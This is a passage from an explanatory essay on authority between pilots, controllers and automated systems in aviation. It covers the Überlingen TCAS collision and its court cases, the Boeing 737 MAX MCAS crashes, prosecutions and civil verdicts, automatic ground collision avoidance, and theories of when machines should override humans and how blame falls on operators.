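The recorded data allow a rough estimate of the vertical distance between the aircraft for each combination. The estimates are based on the assumptions that the Tupolev would have responded to the advisory after five seconds and climbed at 1,500 feet per minute, and that the Boeing would in that case have kept its initial rate of descent.

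| | Boeing stays level, as the controller expected | Boeing follows TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | About 1,100 feet apart | Collision |
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | About 700 feet apart | About 1,400 feet apart |

If both crews had followed the same source, the aircraft would have missed each other comfortably. If the crews followed different sources, one of the two possible combinations would also have been safe, but neither crew could know which combination they were in. The Tupolev's crew did not know that the Boeing had been told to descend, and Nielsen did not know that either aircraft had received an advisory. A pilot who ignored an advisory and stayed level would lose some of the intended separation, while one who flew opposite to the advisory would also cancel out the other crew's manoeuvre.

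TCAS could in principle have prevented the collision by reversing its instructions, so that the Boeing climbed while the Tupolev continued down. The version on board, 7.0, allowed a reversal only when the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in altitude, partly to prevent repeated reversals. Both aircraft were descending from the same height at similar rates, so they stayed almost level with each other and TCAS did not reverse its instructions. Whether they had ever been 100 feet apart later became an issue in court.

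### Conflicting rules on priority

The crews' manuals differed on whether to obey the controller or TCAS, and the Tupolev's flight manual was itself inconsistent. It described the correct execution of controllers' instructions, together with watching the airspace, as the "most important tool" for avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an "additional instrument". A pilot could take this as support for descending. But another page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory, which ruled out descending. A table listed the response to "climb, climb" under the heading "Recommendation to the crew".

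The manufacturer's guide was also inconsistent. Its introduction described the equipment as "a backup to the ATC (Air Traffic Control) system", which might suggest that the controller's instructions took priority. But it later stated that if an advisory conflicted with the controller's clearance, the pilot "must not delay" and must follow the advisory unless invoking emergency authority. The Boeing operator's manual was clearer, instructing crews to start the manoeuvre immediately and never to fly in the opposite direction.

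The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the standards on which national rules are based, had not settled whether pilots should follow an advisory or a controller's instruction when the two conflicted. One of its documents warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but another said that nothing in its procedures should stop pilots "exercising their best judgement and full authority". European guidance from 1998 did state that pilots should follow the advisory, but this was only a recommendation. Russia had its own rule that when aircraft met at the same altitude, a pilot who saw the other aircraft on the left should descend. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so this rule also meant that the Tupolev should descend.

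The rules on responsibility were clearer, but applying them required information that people did not have. Under ICAO's procedures, once an aircraft left its assigned altitude to follow an advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The Boeing did this at 21:34:58. Nielsen did not know, and five seconds later he repeated his order to the Tupolev as though he were still responsible for separating the two aircraft. The HAVEit engineers warned that, in cars, a person's belief about who is in control may differ from the actual state of the system. The same warning applied here to two crews and a controller.

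A 2001 FAA circular also assigned responsibility to crews, stating that a crew that did not respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation". This may be fair to pilots who can see the other aircraft and have decided they can avoid it. It is harder to apply to the Tupolev's crew, who thought they were handing the problem to a controller with a better view of the traffic.

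The BFU investigators named the controller's late intervention and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. They also blamed the Swiss managers who had tolerated single staffing at night, and the incomplete and contradictory rules on TCAS. According to the FAA account, the investigators believed that both crews had followed the procedures their airlines had trained them to use. That is a little generous to the Tupolev crew's training, since the aircraft's manual banned flying against an advisory, but it describes the conflict between the two approaches well.

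### A near-collision in Japan

Something very similar had happened in Japan seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller confused the flight numbers of two Japan Airlines aircraft and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant to tell a DC-10. TCAS then issued a climb advisory to the 747 and a descend advisory to the DC-10. The 747's captain kept descending, as the controller had ordered, while the DC-10's crew followed their advisory and descended too. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision. The 747's captain pushed the nose down so sharply that about a hundred people on board were injured, but nobody died.

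The two crews had therefore shown that a collision like the one at Überlingen was possible. Japan's investigators published their report in July 2002, the same month as the Überlingen collision. In 2010, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the trainee controller and the supervisor for professional negligence, although the captain had also flown against an advisory.

### The rule that TCAS comes first

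On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, the German investigators asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller told them otherwise. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, lists this recommendation with eighteen others. Several dealt with the same conflict, including calls for simulator training for crews, a clearer manual from the manufacturer and automatic transmission of advisories to controllers.

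ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. A controller who learns of an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew report that the conflict is over. This last rule already existed in 2002.

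The new rule gives a machine's instruction priority over a human's, but it leaves the pilot in control of the aircraft. The investigators justified it by arguing that TCAS issues an advisory only when other means of separation have failed or are not working well enough. The earlier comparison of expected losses depends on how often TCAS is right when it contradicts a controller. Controllers separate thousands of aircraft safely every day, but one who has let two aircraft come within 35 seconds of each other has probably missed something.

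Coordination is another reason to follow TCAS, even if its advisories are no better than a person's decision. An advisory is useful because the other crew is probably following the complementary one. A pilot who makes a sensible independent choice may still steer into the other aircraft, because the other crew cannot predict that choice. Neither crew has time to discuss it with the controller. A fixed rule to follow TCAS lets the crews rely on each other even though they cannot communicate.

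The rule has limits because TCAS detects only aircraft with working transponders, and a crew may have an urgent reason to disregard an advisory, such as a warning that they are about to hit the ground. The Tupolev's manual already gave ground-proximity warnings priority over TCAS. The pilot therefore keeps some discretion and has to recognise an exception within a few seconds.

Johnson argued that focusing on the conflict between the controller and the machine could hide earlier mistakes. He wrote that the investigators had said little about how Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, should have assessed the risks of the maintenance work before it started. Swiss air traffic organisations had also missed opportunities to learn from two similar earlier incidents. The question of which order to follow might never have arisen if the controller's warning system and telephone line had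 been working and a second controller had been at work beside him.

### Compliance and automatic manoeuvres

Crews do not always follow the rule that TCAS advisories take priority. When engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used radar to monitor advisories near Boston in the mid-2000s, only about one response in eight was as quick and strong as TCAS's designers had assumed. Most pilots moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently. In roughly a quarter of cases, pilots moved in the opposite direction, sometimes probably because they could see the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. These figures come from one busy area and predate much of the later training, so they do not give a current worldwide rate. Eurocontrol and the airline association IATA have since issued guidance to help airlines measure compliance from recorded flight data, but late, weak and opposite responses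 remain a concern.

Those weaknesses explain the interest in letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. On most aircraft, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and follows the advisory by hand, as the Boeing's captain did in 2002. In 2009, Airbus introduced a function on the A380 that lets an engaged autopilot follow the advisory, and later offered it on other models. The function removes the delay while a pilot reacts and makes a climb or descent in the wrong direction much less likely. The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot and take over, which distinguishes the function from systems that work against the pilot's control inputs.

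Even with such a function, the Tupolev would have begun to climb at 21:34:56 only if the autopilot had still been on, and the crew had just switched off the part that controlled pitch to obey Nielsen. Automation of this kind helps most when the crew are slow to react, and less when they have already chosen another action.

Engineers also changed the logic of TCAS. Version 7.1, which the FAA approved in 2009, can reverse its instructions without the 100-foot difference in altitude that the earlier version required. The European Union has required version 7.1 on airliners since December 2015. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, replaces much of the hand-written logic with tables that computers calculate in advance from a statistical model of how encounters may develop. Standards bodies approved the version for airliners in 2018. Like TCAS, it depends on pilots or an autopilot to carry out its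 advisories.

### Who was held responsible

German law barred the accident investigators from assigning blame or liability, so the courts had to decide both. Nielsen never stood trial. In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him at his home.

In May 2004, the Swiss government accepted part of the responsibility, acknowledging in the Federal Council's *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident* (2004) that errors in Switzerland had contributed to the disaster. The Swiss president apologised to the president of Russia.

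In September 2007, a district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Of those convicted, three managers received suspended prison sentences of twelve months and the fourth employee received a suspended fine. Nielsen could easily have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but the court convicted people who had helped create the conditions in which he worked.

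A court in Konstanz considered whether Germany was liable for the mistakes of a Swiss company. German and Swiss air traffic organisations had agreed that Zurich would control the airspace around Überlingen. In July 2006, the court ruled that Germany owed compensation to Bashkirian Airlines, the Tupolev's operator. It reasoned that air traffic control was a task of the state and that Germany had no valid legal basis for leaving it to a foreign company. The German government appealed. The parties ended the dispute in 2013 before a higher court had decided the legal question, so the ruling never became a settled precedent.

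### The Spanish cases against the manufacturers

Relatives of thirty of the people on the Tupolev also sued Honeywell and Aviation Communication and Surveillance Systems (ACSS), the American companies behind the TCAS equipment. They first went to court in the United States, where a federal judge in New Jersey decided the case had too little connection with the state and sent them to Spain, the flight's destination. They filed their claim in Barcelona in April 2007. Under an international convention on product liability, the Spanish courts had to apply the law of each company's home state, which was New Jersey for Honeywell and Arizona for ACSS.

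The relatives alleged defects of three kinds. An information defect means that the instructions or warnings are inadequate. A manufacturing defect means that a product does not work as its specification requires. A design defect means that the specification itself is unsafe when a better alternative is available. The three courts reached different conclusions, which the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015), the judgment of Spain's Supreme Court, sets out:

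| | Information | Manufacturing | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Barcelona trial court, March 2010** | Defective | Not proved | Not proved |
| **Barcelona appeal court, May 2012** | Defective | Defective | Defective |
| **Supreme Court, January 2015** | Defective | Appeal court's finding stands | Manufacturers not liable |

All three courts accepted that the manufacturers' guide was inadequate. The trial judge found that it did not make clear enough that an advisory took absolute priority over an incompatible order from a controller. Airlines had used the guide to train pilots and write their own manuals, so the judge attributed the lack of clarity in the Tupolev's manual to the guide. The manufacturers replied that the guide was clear and that its readers were professionals. The guide did tell pilots to follow an advisory that was inconsistent with the controller's clearance, which supports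 their argument, but it also called TCAS a backup to air traffic control.

The Tribunal Supremo's role was to correct legal errors and obvious mistakes of fact, so it did not decide afresh whether the manual was clear. It held that the lower courts' reading was open to disagreement but not irrational. It added that the manual had to be particularly clear because Europe had only recently made TCAS compulsory and some pilots came from countries where it was not. Warnings also had to cover foreseeable mistakes by others, such as a controller's order that contradicted TCAS.

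The dispute over manufacturing was about TCAS's failure to reverse its instruction to the Boeing. The relatives argued that the aircraft had been more than 100 feet apart in altitude for long enough that TCAS should have told the Boeing to climb. The trial judge thought this possible or even probable, but wanted greater certainty. The appeal court was convinced, noting that the recorded altitude sometimes stayed the same for four seconds while the aircraft was descending. It concluded that the equipment had processed altitude data too slowly, and that this had prevented a reversal during the 23 seconds in which one was possible.

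The manufacturers answered that the equipment updated its data every second but recorded them less often. The recording also rounded altitudes down in steps of 128 feet, so a descending aircraft could seem to stay level for several seconds. These steps are larger than the 100 feet in dispute, so the recorded altitudes are poor evidence for either side. The companies also relied on the German investigators, who had put the altitude difference at less than 100 feet when the Tupolev's crew received "increase climb". The Tribunal Supremo refused to reweigh the evidence and left the finding in place, so its judgment does not independently establish that the equipment malfunctioned.

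The Supreme Court overruled the appeal court on the question of design. Engineers had known before the collision that TCAS could reverse its instructions too late, or not at all, if one crew ignored an advisory. In 2000, they began work on a software change, CP112. The appeal court held that the manufacturers should have installed it. The companies objected that they could sell only equipment that met the FAA's specification, and that the FAA did not approve an improved version of the change until April 2009, almost seven years after the collision.

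The Tribunal Supremo agreed with them. TCAS units from different manufacturers have to coordinate, so no company could safely change the logic alone, and regulators had to check that a change would not create new dangers. The court excused the manufacturers because binding rules had prevented them from using CP112. It did not accept that a better design had been technically impossible, since CP112 already existed. The FAA, which had set the specification, was not a defendant, so nobody in the case was held responsible for a weakness that engineers already knew about. This resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, although it came from the division of work between manufacturers and a regulator rather than from a machine's unpredictable behavior.

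The companies had also argued that TCAS had created no danger and, at worst, had failed to remove one that the controller and the Tupolev's crew had caused. The court rejected this by comparing TCAS with airbags, seat belts and fire-protection systems. If a defect stops a safety product from preventing the harm it is meant to prevent, the manufacturer can be liable for that harm, even if someone else caused the danger.

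The courts also disagreed about how much blame the manufacturers should bear. The trial judge attributed the collision partly to air traffic control and the Tupolev's crew, and held ACSS responsible for 20 per cent. The appeal court treated the defects in TCAS as the only cause that mattered. For most victims, it set damages at 1.5 million dollars from each company, except where relatives had already settled with Honeywell. The Tribunal Supremo found that the failures of Swiss air traffic control were numerous and serious, and that pilots naturally trusted controllers. Arizona law let the court take this into account, so it halved the damages ACSS owed. New Jersey law did not allow liability to be shared with someone outside the case, so Honeywell did not get the same reduction.

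## Aircraft that overrule the pilot: the 737 MAX and automatic ground collision avoidance

TCAS could advise the Tupolev's crew to climb, but it could not move the controls. Two later systems can, even against the pilot's inputs. MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX, repeatedly pushed the nose down before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Auto-GCAS pulls American fighters out of dives when they are about to hit the ground, and is officially credited with saving about a dozen aircraft. The systems differ in the evidence they act on, how long they act, and how the pilot can override them.

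### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines produce lift and tend to raise the nose further. This makes the control column easier to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, whereas US regulations require it to become harder. Boeing corrected this by adding the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser with thumb switches so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column.

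On the aircraft that crashed, MCAS worked in these steps:

1. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack. Only one of the two flight control computers ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used only the vane on its own side.
2. If the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. It could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
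3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the thumb switches. Pulling back on the column normally stops nose-down trim as well, but Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was active.
4. Five seconds after the pilots released the switches, MCAS could activate again if the measured angle was still too high. It started from wherever the pilots had left the stabiliser.
5. Two cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor. The pilots then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

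When the vane works, the measured angle of attack falls as the nose comes down, and MCAS returns the stabiliser to its original position. A faulty vane can keep showing a high angle whatever the aircraft does, so MCAS pushes the nose down again. If the pilots reverse only part of each MCAS movement, the nose ends up a little lower each time.

In Tessier and Dehais's terms, both the pilots and the software had pre-emptability over the stabiliser, like the operator and the robot in Toulouse. The cutout switches gave the pilots a control guarantee, but a crew would use them only after working out what was wrong.

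Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. Flight tests showed that more was needed at low speeds, so the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Two uncorrected activations could now move the stabiliser through its full nose-down travel of 4.2 degrees. Boeing reviewed its hazard analysis after the change but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the higher limit.

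Boeing's hazard analysis rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", one step below "hazardous", a rating that would generally have meant taking measurements from two sensors. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds, and reasoned that they could hold the nose up with the column alone. In its simulator tests, Boeing never let an unwanted activation run to the full 2.5 degrees, and its analysis did not adequately cover repeated activations. In 2016 Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing's reason was that MCAS worked in the background and crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation.

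### Lion Air Flight 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook continuously to warn of a stall, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. After twelve activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the crew stopped MCAS with the cutout switches. They finished the flight by trimming with the hand wheel. Their report to the mechanics mentioned neither the shaking column nor the switches, so the next crew did not learn about either.

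The aircraft left Jakarta the following morning with 189 people on board. The captain's control column began to shake as the nose wheel lifted off the runway, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. An "AOA DISAGREE" message would have pointed to the angle-of-attack sensors, but Boeing's display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about a fifth of airlines had bought. Boeing had discovered this mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

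About two minutes after take-off, the crew retracted the flaps and the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The captain pulled on the column within two seconds but did not use the trim switches until the movement had ended. He then asked for the flaps to be extended again. This kept MCAS off, although nobody had told the pilots that the system existed or that extending the flaps disabled it.

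The flaps were fully up again at 23:25:27 UTC. In the next five and a quarter minutes, MCAS activated 21 times. The captain trimmed the nose back up after each activation and held the aircraft at around 5,000 feet. The first officer spent much of this time on the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which he could not find at first. The "Runaway Stabilizer" checklist, which leads to the cutout switches, is for a stabiliser that moves continuously. On this flight the stabiliser kept stopping and starting, and the noise of the shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheels.

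At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The investigators' timeline includes no warning from him about how much he had been trimming. The first officer gave three seconds of nose-up trim, which brought the stabiliser to 5.4 units, where lower numbers mean more nose-down. His later inputs were too short:

| Time (UTC) | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim recorded | First officer's pull on the column |
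|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

The first officer said the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered that it was OK. The pull on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, over the 75 pounds that regulations allow for short periods, and the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. MCAS activated once more a second before the recording ended at 23:31:54.

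Indonesia's accident investigators rejected Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. Boeing had assumed in its hazard analysis that pilots would trim away the force on the control column. Both Lion Air crews reacted quickly to that force, but they did so by pulling on the column, and neither crew consistently trimmed the force away. The investigators also thought the crew should have known about MCAS, because they would then have had a better chance of finding the cause in time.

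### The second crash and the redesign

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 just after it left Addis Ababa. The crew used the switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, which left them in control of the stabiliser. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabiliser stopped them from turning the wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

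Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than a few degrees. It activates once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser too far for a pilot to hold the nose up with the column alone. Boeing also made the missing alert work on every aircraft, and the FAA required pilots to train for these failures in a simulator.

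### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. Some black out in tight turns, when acceleration drains blood from the brain. Others lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice how low they are. The Air Force has attributed about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. The F-16 already had ground warnings, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them.

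Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. The computer continuously compares the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map and calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. The system flies this recovery only when the path is about to come within a safety margin of the terrain, and it returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

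An earlier recovery would leave more room for error, but it could interfere with fighter pilots, who often dive at the ground or fly low through valleys on purpose. That would be dangerous in combat, and pilots would switch the system off. The developers therefore had test pilots fly towards terrain to find out how late an alert pilot would pull up. They set the system to act later than that, with roughly a second and a half or less remaining. By then, a pilot who has done nothing is probably unable to act or has not seen the danger.

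The developers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, the second that it not impede the pilot, and the third that it avoid collisions, which was its purpose. If its data are unreliable, or if it could save an aircraft only by obstructing normal flying, the system is supposed not to intervene. The developers accepted that it would therefore fail to prevent some crashes. A pilot who disagrees with a recovery can stop it with a paddle switch on the control stick.

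In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 rolled into a steep dive from about 17,000 feet with its afterburner lit. His instructor, flying another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) pulled it up from below 9,000 feet as he was regaining consciousness. Some of the pilots in the dozen or so officially counted recoveries might have pulled up in time without the system, but it is hard to doubt that it saved this one.

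### When a machine should act instead of warning

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability to ask when a machine should take over without permission. Their first example is a driver who does not brake although the car ahead is slowing sharply. If the car's computer only warns the driver, three things have to go right to prevent a crash:

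P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer recognises that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

If the computer brakes by itself, the third factor no longer applies. Automatic braking therefore prevents at least as many crashes as a warning does, and more if drivers sometimes ignore warnings or respond too late. False alarms are equally frequent with both, because they come from the same misjudgement of the traffic. But needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision, whereas a needless warning is only annoying.

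Inagaki and Sheridan do not put a price on these mistakes. The following example does so with invented numbers, purely as an illustration. Let *q* be the probability that the danger is real when the alarm goes off, *f* the probability that a warned human fails to prevent the crash, *C* the cost of a crash and *K* the cost of a needless intervention. Assume that the machine's action always works and that a needless warning costs nothing. The average loss per alarm is *q* × *f* × *C* if the machine warns and (1 − *q*) × *K* if it acts, so acting is better when

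*K* < *C* × *q* × *f* / (1 − *q*)

Suppose a warned human fails 30 per cent of the time. If half of all alarms are true, the machine should act as long as a needless intervention does less than 30 per cent as much harm as a crash. Most needless braking does far less. If only one alarm in a hundred is true, the limit falls to about 0.3 per cent, so needless interventions that cause a crash once in 300 times are too dangerous.

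Even a good detector can have a low *q*. If one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector that catches every danger and raises a false alarm in only 1 per cent of safe situations will still produce about a hundred false alarms for every true one.

A machine that waits can gather more evidence and raise *q*, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a late warning leaves the human less time to respond. Waiting therefore strengthens the case for automatic action in two ways, because more of the alarms are true and more of the people warned fail to respond. Auto-GCAS is an extreme case, since it waits until an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. An alarm is therefore likely to be true, and an unconscious pilot will not respond to any warning, which puts *f* close to 1. A needless recovery usually means a few seconds of unwanted climbing, away from the most immediate danger.

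The original MCAS did badly on every term. Boeing did not expect ordinary crews ever to need it, so even a rare fault in an angle-of-attack sensor could account for most of its activations in airline service. Such faults were foreseeable, since the 737 fleet had recorded 25 false or unexplained stall warnings around take-off in seventeen years, mostly because of these sensors. The high angle-of-attack reading was false on both accident flights and on the Lion Air flight the day before that airline's crash. Even a correct activation would prevent less than one crash on average, because MCAS mainly corrected the feel of the control column and the crew had a separate stall warning.

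One needless activation was manageable, roughly as Boeing had assumed, but the activations repeated and together could cause the loss of the aircraft. If *K* is as large as *C* in the illustration, acting makes sense only when more than 77 per cent of alarms are true. In the redesigned system, a second sensor removes most false alarms, and the limit of a single, restricted activation means the remaining ones do little harm.

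Whether people accept such a system also depends on how it intervenes. Inagaki and Sheridan's second example is a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car behind. The computer can block the steering, which they call hard protection, or make the wheel stiffer so that a determined driver can still turn it, which they call soft protection. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept hard protection, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but dislike being stopped from doing what they want.

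Auto-GCAS mostly does what a pilot has failed to do, and it is a form of soft protection because the pilot can override it with the paddle switch. MCAS was also nominally soft protection, since the thumb switches always overrode it. But the pilots, who did not know what they were overriding, had to do so every few seconds for as long as the flight lasted.

### Blaming the crews

Inagaki and Sheridan warn against blaming operators simply because they had full authority, when they had too little time to use it. Much of the early reaction to the MAX crashes blamed the pilots in this way. After the first crash, Boeing's public statement dwelt on the airline's maintenance and the previous crew's use of the cutout switches. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House of Representatives'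 transport committee, told a hearing the next month that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

Accident investigators never fully agreed about the pilots' role in the crashes. The official cause of the Lion Air crash included the pilots' performance. In a passage reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Indonesian investigators listed weaknesses in manual flying, use of checklists and communication that had already shown up in training. Ethiopia's final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives only repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false sensor reading as the probable cause. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, objected that a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane and that Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before the crash. The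 summary by the French agency BEA, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, lists inappropriate actions by the crew alongside the damaged sensor and MCAS.

Both the crews and Boeing made mistakes. A better-coordinated crew might have saved Flight 610, as another crew had saved the same aircraft a day earlier. But Boeing had designed a system whose safety depended on pilots diagnosing its failure, and then withheld the information that would have most helped Flight 610's crew diagnose it.

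### Moral crumple zones

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of an impact to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator who had only limited control over a system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense.

Her main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled the nose up. The other tried to push it down, but the Airbus's control sticks do not move together, so neither could feel what his colleague was doing. The angle of attack eventually reached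 41 degrees, when 10 was enough to cause a stall. The computer treated such an extreme reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid and the warning sounded again. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators cited the crew's responses along with their training and the feedback they received from the aircraft. American news reports led with the pilots' failure to understand the situation. They mentioned lower down, if at all, that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes. Elish traces this focus on the pilots partly to the rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly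 if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes a crash, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure is attributed to the pilot.

Elish does not claim that the pilots made no mistakes. Her evidence is press coverage and official documents, which show how people told the story but not how many people believed it. Later experiments on drivers of automated cars measure blame more directly.

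The first months of the MAX affair fit her account closely. The pilots were the people nearest to the crash, they had little control over MCAS, and blaming their supposed errors protected the aircraft's reputation. They had even less chance than the crew of Flight 447, because the computers on that flight had returned control of a flyable aircraft to the crew, while MCAS kept working against the MAX pilots.

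The blame did not stay with the crews. Elish notes that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a widely reported accident, and that the operators of the Therac-25 radiation machine largely escaped one because months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer when the press took up the story. With the MAX, the crews were blamed early, and inquiries later pointed to the manufacturer. The second crash, less than five months after the first, made a shared defect hard to deny. MCAS had done what its specification required. In Elish's other cases, this helped to shift blame onto the operator, but with the MAX the specification itself became the scandal.

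### The prosecutions

Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's former chief technical pilot, was the only person to stand trial in the United States over the two crashes. He had dealt with the FAA on manuals and training. In messages from November 2016, he told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2021, alleging that he had hidden from the FAA that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that the government was making him a scapegoat. In March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

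Forkner was not an operator, so Elish's term does not strictly cover him. But his defence made a similar argument, that he was a fairly junior figure, close to one visible decision, who faced prison for a product that many engineers, managers and regulators had approved.

The case against Boeing rested on much the same conduct. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts the case's history in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). In January 2021, the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, it filed an agreement to defer prosecution, in which Boeing admitted responsibility for the employees' acts. Prosecutors had not consulted the victims' families, and a judge later found that this violated the families' rights.

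In May 2024, the department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because of a diversity provision on choosing an independent monitor. The rejection ended up helping Boeing (Fortune, 2025). It reopened negotiations, the government changed, and by May 2025 the department had abandoned both the plea and the charge. Instead, Boeing promised to pay or invest another 1.1 billion dollars in fines, compensation and safety measures. It could also choose its own compliance consultant in place of a monitor (Fortune, 2025).

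O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, saying he had no authority to reject the deal. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes his view that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit turned down the families' challenge. It held that prosecutors had consulted them adequately this time and that crime victims' rights did not extend to a review of the dismissal itself. The court refused a rehearing in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

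The appeals court attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. Boeing was largely responsible for that unfamiliarity, so the knowledge condition for blame counts in the crews' favour and against the company, even though the court's phrase, read alone, could seem to blame the crews.

### The civil verdicts

Boeing settled nearly all the families' lawsuits on confidential terms, as La Télé's *Crash d’un 737 MAX* (2026) reports. By August 2026, three cases over the Ethiopian crash had reached a jury verdict, all in Chicago:

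| Verdict | Victim | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Shikha Garg, a United Nations environmental worker | $28.45 million |
| May 2026 | Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old employee of a global non-profit | $49.5 million |
| August 2026 | Mick Ryan, an engineer with the UN's World Food Programme | $29 million |

Garg's family was to receive about $35.8 million, including interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim’s Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025). Yamat (2026) reported the award to Stumo's family, and CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026) reported the award to Ryan's family.

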